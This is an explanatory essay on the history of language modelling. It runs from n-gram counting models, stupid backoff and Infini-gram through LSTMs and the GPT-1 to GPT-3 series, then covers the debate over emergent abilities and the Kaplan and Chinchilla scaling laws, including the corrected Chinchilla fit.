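*Language Models*, a university lecture (Boyd-Graber, 2011), uses a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so a two-word model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". But "like" never follows "I", so the model gives "I like ham" a probability of zero, even though it is good English.

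The standard remedy is to back off to a shorter sequence. "Like" appears once in the 14-word corpus, so its frequency is 0.071. The model reduces this figure because a shorter context is weaker evidence. Multiplying it by a penalty of 0.4, for example, gives "like" a score of 0.029 after "I".

More careful methods also correct the counts for shorter sequences. "Angeles" may appear often in a newspaper, but it occurs only after "Los", so it is a bad guess anywhere else. Kneser-Ney smoothing, for many years the best method, handles this by counting how many different words a word follows.

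Longer contexts help at first. In Boyd-Graber's figures for models trained on 38 million words, perplexity is 962 with no context, 170 with one previous word and 109 with two. But the number of possible sequences grows much faster than any supply of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{25}$ possible five-word sequences. Two trillion words of text contain at most $2 \times 10^{12}$ of them. Nearly all the possible sequences are nonsense, but even if only one in a billion made sense, there would be $10^{16}$ sensible ones, 5,000 times as many as the text could contain. Most would never appear, let alone often enough to give a reliable count.

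Counting models do better on real text than this calculation suggests, because people reuse stock phrases. Short sequences from a new document often appear in a large corpus, but they may leave out the word needed for the prediction. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example "London is the biggest city in". A three-word model uses only "city in", so it has no basis for ranking England above France. Extending the context to the whole sentence brings back the problem of unseen sequences, since a search engine usually finds no exact match for an ordinary sentence.

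### Trillions of words at Google

Counting models were useful all the same. Translation systems of the 2000s combined two models, as a patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explains. To translate a French sentence $f$, the system looked for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

$$p(e) \times p(f \mid e)$$

The first factor measures how plausible the English is, and the second measures how well the two sentences match. Developers estimated the second from existing translations, but the first is given by a language model, which can be trained on any English text, and such text was plentiful. In a 2006 announcement republished by KDnuggets (2006), Google said that such models had usually been trained on a few billion words at most, and that it had expanded its own data tenfold three times, to a trillion words from public web pages.

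The following year Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, used up to two trillion tokens of text and counted sequences of up to five tokens. Kneser-Ney smoothing took a lot of computation at that size, so they introduced a cruder method called "stupid backoff". It uses the raw count ratio if the full sequence has occurred. Otherwise it drops the earliest word, tries again and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty. The scores don't add up to one, so they aren't true probabilities and can't be used to compute perplexity, but a translation system only needs to rank candidates. According to Boyd-Graber, stupid backoff overtook Kneser-Ney in translation quality once there was enough text.

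Translation quality tended to rise by a roughly constant amount each time the data doubled. The blog post *The End of the Road for "The More Data The Better" Assumption?* (2011) quotes a press article that puts Google's figure at about 0.5% per doubling. At that rate, a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, improves the output by around 5%. Google's figure was for translated text, and researchers found that adding text for the language model helped somewhat less. Google also said it was running out of new data to add.

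Perplexity shows a similar slowdown. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports that increasing a counting model's stored sequences from 15 million to 12.7 billion cut its perplexity from 190 to 108 and also reduced speech recognition errors. But *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) estimates, by extrapolation, that beyond a trillion words, each further tenfold increase in text lowers a five-word model's perplexity by less than 6%. At that rate, halving the perplexity would take at least eleven tenfold increases, or 100 billion times as much text. Extra compute could not replace the extra text, because counting the same text again would not change the model.

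### Counting with no limit on length

Five-word models may have been a poor test of prediction by counting word sequences, since they discard so much context. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the five-word limit. Its index covers five trillion tokens, and for each prediction the model uses the longest stretch of immediately preceding text that occurs in its data.

Their program lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, because a table of all such sequences would be impossibly large. All the occurrences of a phrase are then next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. For 1.4 trillion tokens, this index takes about 10 terabytes, compared with 28 terabytes for a table of five-token counts alone.

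Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with a smaller index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The unlimited model predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a five-token model. The unlimited model's accuracy exceeded 75% when it could match at least 15 preceding tokens.

The model seems to get these scores by being good at finishing words and names, such as "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It is poor at predicting the first token of a name, where a writer often has to know a fact. Its 47% accuracy therefore doesn't mean it contains 47% of what a reader needs to know.

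*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites evidence that the predictions of neural networks closely track n-gram probabilities, especially early in training. In one study it describes, a rule built from n-grams could reproduce a neural model's top prediction 68–79% of the time. That study looked for the best rule separately for each token, so the figure shows how often a suitable rule exists. Knowing in advance which rule to use is harder.

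Liu and colleagues also combined counting with neural models by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{count}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{neural}}$$

This lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 from 22.86 to 13.58, which is better than the 14.61 that the largest GPT-2, with more than ten times as many parameters, reached without counting. But this comparison favors counting, because the counts came from the Pile, the collection that also supplied the test text, while GPT-2 had trained on other data. GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, gives a fairer comparison. Counting improved the version with 125 million parameters from 14.08 to 10.79, but the version with 1.3 billion reached 8.61 without it. Counting therefore closed about 60% of the gap in perplexity between the two networks, but the larger one had also learned things from the same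 text that counting didn't supply.

Even Llama-2 70B, a much larger model from Meta, improved from 4.65 to 3.95 with counts from 1.8 trillion tokens. In preliminary experiments, however, the combination could make generated text worse, because the counting model sometimes predicted an irrelevant token and the text then went off topic.

### Networks that learn which words are alike

In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a neural network to address the shortage of repeated word sequences in training text. The network learned a list of numbers for each word and predicted the next word from the lists for the preceding words. Words used in similar ways ended up with similar numbers, so a training sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom could make one about a dog running in a room more probable. A counting model learns almost nothing about the second sentence from the first, because they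 share hardly any words.

This network still had a fixed window. In 2010 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a running summary of what it has read, so its context has no set limit. Models based on word counts nevertheless remained standard. *Large, Pruned or Continuous Space Language Models on a GPU* (Schwenk, Rousseau and Attik, 2012) describes one such type, backoff models, as the dominant approach for several decades. The paper was presented at a workshop called "Will We Ever Really Replace the N-gram Model?"

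*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a common test for the rival methods, with about 0.8 billion words of training text. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) described much better recurrent networks trained on this text. They were LSTMs, which have gates that help them retain information over many steps.

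| Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word counts with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| Recurrent network from 2015 | 4.1 | 68.3 |
| Recurrent network with n-gram features, the previous best single model | 20 | 51.3 |
| LSTM with 512 units | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| LSTM with 2,048 units | 0.83 | 43.7 |
| Best single LSTM | 1.04 | 30.0 |

All of these models were trained on the same text to predict the next word. The best LSTM had fewer parameters than the counting model and less than half its perplexity. The 2015 recurrent network had 4.1 billion parameters but did no better than the counting model, so using a neural network with many parameters was not enough to improve on counting. Averaging ten LSTMs gave a perplexity of 26.1, and adding the counting model lowered it only to 25.1. The best result, 23.7, came from combining the ten LSTMs with a more elaborate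 n-gram model.

The LSTM's advantage over counting was largest on rare words, where a model has few examples and must use what it has learned from other words. The best version built each word's representation from the word's letters. It placed the misspelling "incerdible", which was not in its training data, closest to "incredible", whereas a counting model would treat it as an unknown word.

The best LSTM trained for three weeks on 32 graphics processors, which took far more compute than counting a billion words. But a smaller LSTM overtook the previous best single model after two hours, and the counting model could not have used the extra time. Next-word prediction was already decades old, and Google had trained counting models on thousands of times as much text. The improvement came from a model that could generalise from one sentence to another and use more compute.

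### Could these systems have done tasks written as text?

Perplexity may be the wrong test if the important innovation was framing tasks as text to be continued. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, a survey from 2001, lists uses such as speech recognition, handwriting recognition and spelling correction. In these systems, the language model typically helped to choose between candidates proposed by another component. Researchers seldom gave a language model an instruction and asked it to continue, so the lack of reported successes on tasks posed this way is weak evidence that the models couldn't do them.

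Counting models would probably do badly if given a document, a question about it and a space for the answer, because their design limits how much of the input they can use. A five-token model uses only the last four tokens, so it can't use the document. The unlimited model can use more, but only as far back as the exact wording also occurs in its corpus. If the question is new, it can't use the document and probably can't use the start of the question. The answer will also often begin with a name, where this model's predictions are weakest.

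The objection has more force for recurrent networks. Jozefowicz and colleagues mention language models trained on film subtitles that could give basic answers to questions about the colours of objects and facts about people. The One Billion Word benchmark would have revealed little of this ability, because its sentences are shuffled, leaving no connected documents to ask about.

Of the best LSTM's 1.04 billion parameters, 820 million were in the final layer, which converts the network's internal state into scores for nearly 800,000 words. Its total therefore makes it seem closer in size to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, than it was. A recurrent network with more of its parameters in other layers, trained on connected text and given written instructions, might have been able to do more than the perplexities suggest. The results up to 2016 don't show whether it would have. GPT-1 doesn't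 either, because when OpenAI built it two years later, it changed the network, the training text and the tests all at once.

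## From GPT-1 to GPT-3: one objective at growing size

Until about 2015, researchers mostly used next-word predictors to help other systems choose between candidate sentences. Over the next five years, researchers at Google and OpenAI found that a trained predictor was a good starting point for other tasks, that it could attempt some tasks with no further training, and that it could pick up a task from examples in its input. The training objective hardly changed, while OpenAI's largest model grew from roughly 80 million parameters to 175 billion.

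### Pretraining before labelled data

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained LSTMs on several document classification tasks, including labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Training on labelled reviews alone was unstable, and even a carefully tuned network got 13.5% of the test reviews wrong. They then tried training the network first on unlabelled text, either to predict the next word or as a sequence autoencoder, which reads a whole document and then reproduces it. Next-word pretraining cut the error to 7.64% according to the paper's table, though its text gives 8.98%. The autoencoder cut it to 7.24%, slightly better than the best earlier result.

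Next-word prediction had a serious rival from the start in the autoencoder. Next-word prediction did slightly better at sorting newsgroup messages by topic, with an error of 15.3% against 15.6%, but worse on single sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with 21.7% against 20.3%. A network with no pretraining also got 20.3% on Rotten Tomatoes. More text made a bigger difference than the choice of objective. When Dai and Le pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, its error on Rotten Tomatoes fell to 16.7%. They suspected that next-word prediction was too short-term an objective, because a network might keep only the information that helps predict the next few words.

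A result from OpenAI two years later gave reason to doubt this. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with roughly 80 million parameters on 82 million Amazon product reviews for about a month. The network predicted the next byte, which in English is usually a single character. Although it was trained without sentiment labels, one of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether the review so far was positive or negative. A cut-off on this "sentiment neuron" classified 92.3% of IMDB reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network generated favourable reviews, and at a negative value it mostly generated complaints.

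The researchers thought the network had probably learned sentiment because it helps predict the rest of a review. This is a small-scale example of the detective-novel argument, with evidence from a real training run. But what the network learned depended heavily on its training text. It did poorly at judging how closely two image captions were related, presumably because product reviews contain little like them. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy rose only a little over one percentage point when the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It reached 95.2%, just below the 95.6% of a simple classifier based on sequences of up to five words. The researchers proposed using a larger model and a wider mix of text.

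### From fine-tuning to examples in the prompt

OpenAI followed both suggestions in the GPT series, and also changed how it gave the models tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | How OpenAI posed a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | About 100 million | Over 7,000 unpublished books | Further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | Millions of web pages | As text to continue |
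| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages | As text to continue, often with 10 to 100 examples |

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1, which used a transformer instead of a recurrent network. They trained it on books because these contain long connected passages, unlike the shuffled sentences of the One Billion Word benchmark. They then fine-tuned the model separately for each task by adding a small output layer and training the network further on labelled examples. To test whether one sentence implied another, for instance, they joined the two sentences with a marker between them. The input was therefore already a single text, but the new layer output a category rather than a continuation of the text.

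GPT-1 beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tests. The full model averaged 74.7 on a set of eight tasks. Without pretraining, the average fell 14.8 points to 59.9, and with an LSTM in place of the transformer, it fell 5.6 points to 69.1. However, the researchers compared next-word pretraining only with no pretraining, so another objective might have produced much of the same gain.

OpenAI's researchers also tested GPT-1 on some tasks without fine-tuning. To judge the sentiment of a sentence, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Scores on such tests rose steadily during pretraining.

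With GPT-2, this kind of test became the main one. Radford and colleagues argued that a general system has to learn from many tasks, and that a labelled dataset, however large, counts as only one example of a task. Machine-learning systems typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, so this approach would require more datasets than anyone could easily build. Text from the web offered a way round this. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 55 on CoQA, a test in which a model reads a document and answers a series of questions about it, with partial credit for overlapping words. This matched or beat three of the four baseline systems, although GPT-2 had used none of the more than 127,000 training examples. It was still far from practical use. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, reports that GPT-2 was more than 35 points behind the best CoQA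 system by 2020 and answered only 4% of a set of real search questions correctly.

With GPT-3, OpenAI put worked examples into the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue. This is called few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, and a one-shot prompt adds a single example. One of OpenAI's tests was to restore a word after someone had moved its last letters to the front. A short prompt in that style might read:

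- dengar = garden
- netpla = planet
- lowyel = yellow
- tlecas =

GPT-3 processes these lines as one text and computes a probability for each token that could follow the last equals sign. On its own, "tlecas =" could come from a computer program or a page of algebra, so almost anything might come next. The three lines above it make an English word much more likely, especially the one formed by moving the first few letters to the end. If the model has picked up the pattern, "castle" becomes the most probable continuation. The model's parameters don't change, so the examples have no effect on the next prompt. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 got 3.7% of these words right with no examples, 21.7% with one and 37.9% with a hundred.

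It isn't clear whether examples in a prompt teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it met in training. The GPT-3 paper suggests that this depends on the task, since a model probably learns from the examples how to unscramble words but must have learned to translate during pretraining.

Examples in the prompt can also lower a small model's score. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, fill-in-the-blank examples show that the answer must be a single word. They raised the largest GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4%, but lowered the score of the smallest version, with 125 million parameters, from 42.7% to 22.0%. Both models had the same training objective and were given the same kind of prompt, so the benefit of the examples depended on size.

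### Eight models with the same objective

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. All eight learned next-word prediction from the same mixture of text, and each processed 300 billion tokens. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of parameters rose 1,400-fold, and so did training compute, by the rule $C \approx 6ND$. The comparison therefore holds the data and the objective fixed but can't separate the effect of size from the effect of compute. OpenAI also adjusted settings such as the learning rate to suit each size, which a fair test requires.

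Loss fell smoothly across the series, continuing the trend that Kaplan and colleagues had found in smaller models. Scores on individual tasks followed several patterns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with few-shot prompts.

| Parameters (billions) | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 33.5 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 0.35 | 43.1 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
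| 0.76 | 51.3 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 | 54.9 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 | 62.9 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
| 6.7 | 67.3 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
| 13 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 | 79.3 | 71.2 | 100 | 36.8 |

In HellaSwag, a model chooses the best of four endings to a story or a set of instructions, so guessing gives 25%. In TriviaQA, it answers general-knowledge questions without being given any documents. Both scores rose at every step. The TriviaQA score rose about 20 points for each tenfold increase in size, and the largest model beat a fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% and could search 21 million documents. A steady rise is plausible because a larger model can store more facts, and each extra fact lets it answer a few more questions.

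On two-digit addition, by contrast, the six smallest models got at most 12% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got more than half, and the largest got them all. Three-digit accuracy rose from under 10% at 13 billion parameters to 80.2% at 175 billion. Memorisation probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

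ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one passage implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using questions written to fool language models. Guessing gives about 33%. A hundredfold increase in size, from 125 million parameters to 13 billion, made no clear difference, and the largest model did only slightly better. On WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest model scored 49.4%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even after the researchers had tried several ways of phrasing the question.

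These results only partly fit the idea that next-word prediction gives a model many skills early in a weak form. Performance on HellaSwag and TriviaQA roughly followed that pattern, but the models could barely add until they were large. The results also don't fit the idea that scale improves every skill, since accuracy on WiC was still at chance with 1,400 times as much compute.

### Are abrupt gains real?

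In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Whether an ability counts as emergent may depend on the test, because GPT-3's scores on unscrambling rotated words rose fairly steadily with model size, from 4.6% to 37.9%.

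In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that such jumps might be a mirage produced by the way researchers score the answers, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Suppose an answer has $k$ digits and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. If a test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is

$$p^k$$

As $p$ rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, the scores for a five-digit answer are 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The model improves at an even pace, but its score rises slowly at first and then quickly. A measure that gives partial credit would show a steadier rise.

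GPT-3's results allow a rough check of this explanation. If every answer in the two-digit addition test had three digits, the few-shot scores would imply per-digit accuracies of 27% for the smallest model, 49% at 6.7 billion parameters and 82% at 13 billion. Per-digit accuracy would then have risen by 22 points as size grew 54-fold, and by another 33 points as size doubled. So the scoring rule explains some of the abruptness, but apparently not all of it. The calculation is crude because some sums have fewer digits and errors in neighbouring digits are related. The probability that each model gave to the correct answer would be a better measure.

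Another explanation is that larger models get predictably better at using examples in a prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes this view, along with the suggestion that later training to follow instructions plays a part. The GPT-3 models had no such training. Examples can't fully explain the improvement in addition either, because zero-shot scores, measured without examples in the prompt, also jumped, from 2.5% at 6.7 billion parameters to 15.4% at 13 billion and 76.9% at 175 billion.

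Some researchers have since focused on loss instead of size. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, found that certain abilities appear once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous measures. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a way to resolve much of the dispute, because a model stays at chance on a hard task until its loss crosses the threshold. The review also describes abrupt changes within a single training run. In a study of 34 transformers, every model with more than one layer suddenly became better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens.

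In October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented emergent abilities as contested. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* reports results that fit a real transition, but it tested too few models to be sure. The two sides may be closer than they seem. Loss can improve smoothly while a model goes from useless to reliable at addition, and reliability matters more than loss to anyone who needs correct sums.

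If the threshold account is right, it also weakens the case that size itself matters. A larger network would matter because it reaches a lower loss, and a smaller one might reach the same loss with more text or a better design. GPT-3's eight models can't be used to test this because they all processed the same number of tokens.

### Size was not the only change

Within the eight-model series, size and compute are the only plausible explanation for the large differences in scores. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is harder to attribute, because OpenAI also used more text, a wider range of sources and longer training. On the CoQA test, with no examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 81.5, compared with GPT-2's 55. The GPT-3 version with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, scored 65.3, so about two-fifths of the gain on this test came without any increase in size. Some of that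 may reflect differences in how OpenAI ran the test, but most of it probably came from better data and longer training, which is itself a form of scale.

Every GPT model learned next-word prediction, so the series can't show whether another objective would have done as well at the same size. OpenAI chose this objective partly for convenience. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* explains that its researchers used autoregressive models because these models make it easy to generate text and compute the probability of a given answer.

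The same paper suggests that this choice may have hurt GPT-3. Unlike next-word predictors, models such as BERT and T5 can use the text on both sides of a token, which could help with filling in blanks, comparing two passages or rereading a long one before giving a short answer. GPT-3 did badly on some tasks of these kinds, including WiC, ANLI and some reading tests. The researchers guessed that a two-sided model as large as GPT-3 would do better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning, and they called for someone to build one.

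Results on WiC hint that GPT-3's one-sided context is a weakness. The large version of BERT, with only about 300 million parameters, scored 69.6%, 20 points more than GPT-3. But BERT was fine-tuned on labelled examples, while GPT-3 had only 32 examples in its prompt, so the gap may be due more to fine-tuning than to BERT's two-sided context.

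## What scaling laws measure and what they hold fixed

In the GPT-3 series, size and compute rose together, and researchers run scaling studies to separate their effects. They train dozens or hundreds of fairly small models, varying the size, the amount of text or the compute, and fit a curve to the resulting losses. They can then extend the curve to estimate the loss of a model so expensive that they could train it only once. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines a scaling law as a way to make such estimates.

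The curve is usually a power law. If the loss falls with the number of parameters as $L = kN^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\log L = \log k - \alpha \log N$$

This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope gives the scaling exponent $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.076, each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by about 16%, because $10^{-0.076}$ is about 0.84.

### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Their parameter counts left out the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token. When the models had plenty of text and training time, the loss followed

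$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

This gives a loss of 4.02 for a million parameters and 2.38 for a billion. When text was the bottleneck, the loss fell as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of 0.095. When compute was the bottleneck and the researchers divided it in the best way, the exponent was 0.050. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute ($2^{20}$). Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in these lines, though they expected one eventually.

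The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more than its shape. LSTMs trained on the same text matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later tokens, where there was more context to use.

The study's main recommendation was to use most of any additional compute to train a larger model. The best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.73}$, and the amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$. With a thousand times the compute, a developer should therefore train a model about 155 times as large on about 6.5 times as much text. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with size. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their training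 curves explains the result. It treats loss as the sum of a part due to limited size and a part due to limited training. Ten times as many training steps shrink the training part by 83%, while ten times as many parameters shrink the size part by only 16%. The training part soon becomes small, so most of the extra compute has to go toward a larger model.

Developers largely followed this advice. Over the next two years the largest models grew from 175 billion parameters to 530 billion, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

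### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and amount of training data in three ways.

One method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and find which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small for its budget can't use the text well, and one that is too large is trained on too little of it, so the loss is lowest at a size in between. The third method was to fit a single formula to all the final losses.

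| Estimate | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | $C^{0.73}$ | $C^{0.27}$ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, best run at each level of compute | $C^{0.50}$ | $C^{0.50}$ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, single formula | $C^{0.46}$ | $C^{0.54}$ |

By these estimates, a model trained with a thousand times as much compute should have roughly 32 times as many parameters and 32 times as much training text. A model as large as GPT-3 should be trained on about 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as OpenAI used.

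DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test their estimates, Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. The gain may not be due entirely to the change in model size and amount of data, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same text sources. But the result matched what the researchers had predicted from smaller experiments, and a model a quarter of Gopher's size also needs much less compute to run.

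### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, lasting about 130 billion tokens, for models of every size. Partway through such a run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be if the schedule had been set to end there. Using losses from the middle of long runs therefore made training on less text look less effective than it was.

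Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation by reproducing the 2020 law on two datasets and then correcting its faults. They found that careful lowering of the learning rate wasn't essential. Their results agreed very closely with Chinchilla once they had counted the compute used by the network's last layer, corrected the length of the warm-up, and tuned the optimiser separately for each model size.

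The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 study it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla, a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would reach its ideal training length before the warm-up ended, and many of the 2020 models were that small. The warm-up worsened the results of short runs at small budgets but not at large ones, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

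*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the disagreement to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, combined with the small scale of the 2020 models. A network with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters without its embeddings and 51 million with them. A network of GPT-2's design has 1.47 billion and 1.56 billion, respectively. The larger network is therefore 59 times the size of the smaller one by the 2020 count, but only 31 times by the full count. This overlaps with Porian and colleagues' finding about the last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and takes up a large share of a small network's compute.

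Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, has since said that a bug made the original law wrong, according to *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news report by 新智元. In all these explanations, the fault lies in the experiments or the counting, not in the training objective, which was the same in both studies.

### Dividing a model's loss into parts

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

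$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to limited data. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, they give

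$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(1.75 \times 10^{11})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(3 \times 10^{11})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002$$

About 80% of GPT-3's avoidable loss comes from limited data. For Chinchilla, the size term rises to 0.083 and the data term falls to 0.163, for a total of 1.937. These figures are for DeepMind's text and tokenizer, so the 2.002 for GPT-3 is an estimate of the loss DeepMind would have got from a model of that size trained on that much text, not the loss OpenAI measured.

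The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the original paper. The position of each dot gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. When they fitted the same formula to these points, the size exponent $\alpha$ hardly changed, at 0.3478, but the data exponent $\beta$ rose to 0.3658. The other constants were $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$ and $B = 2085.43$.

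They traced the difference to two mistakes. The original paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the curve had also stopped too early, as one of the Chinchilla researchers later confirmed. The paper's confidence interval for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a warning sign, because an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

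| Part of the loss | GPT-3, published constants | Chinchilla, published constants | GPT-3, corrected fit | Chinchilla, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| From limited size | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.081 |
| From limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total | 2.002 | 1.937 | 2.009 | 1.974 |

(Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

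The correction changes the data terms most. It also removes a conflict between the published formula, which implies a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla, which had 20. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget in the best way, 1% more parameters and 1% more text lower the loss by the same amount. Otherwise, shifting compute from one to the other would lower it further. The reduction from 1% more of either is proportional to its term in the formula multiplied by its exponent. With the published constants, these products for Chinchilla are 0.028 for size and 0.046 for data, which would mean DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more text. In the corrected fit, both products are 0.028 and the best ratio is about 20, in line with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods.

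The corrected fit also implies that GPT-3's imbalance between model size and training text wasted less compute than the published constants suggest. Under the corrected fit, a model with about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens would reach the same loss as the GPT-3 configuration with about 60% of the compute. Under the published constants, a third would have been enough. GPT-3 therefore used about 1.6 to 3 times as much compute as that loss required, which is a small factor next to the 1,400-fold range of compute across the GPT-3 series.

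### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Fits that agree closely within the range of the experiments can differ much more outside it. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original constants before rounding give a loss of 2.531 and the corrected ones give 2.530. For Chinchilla, which is larger than any of the models used in the fit, they give 1.921 and 1.974. For a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens, the gap grows to 0.10.

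Such errors can reverse comparisons between the value of size and data. With the published constants, an infinitely large network trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, which would be a strong argument for data over size. With the digits lost to rounding restored, the infinitely large network has the lower loss, as it does in the corrected fit.

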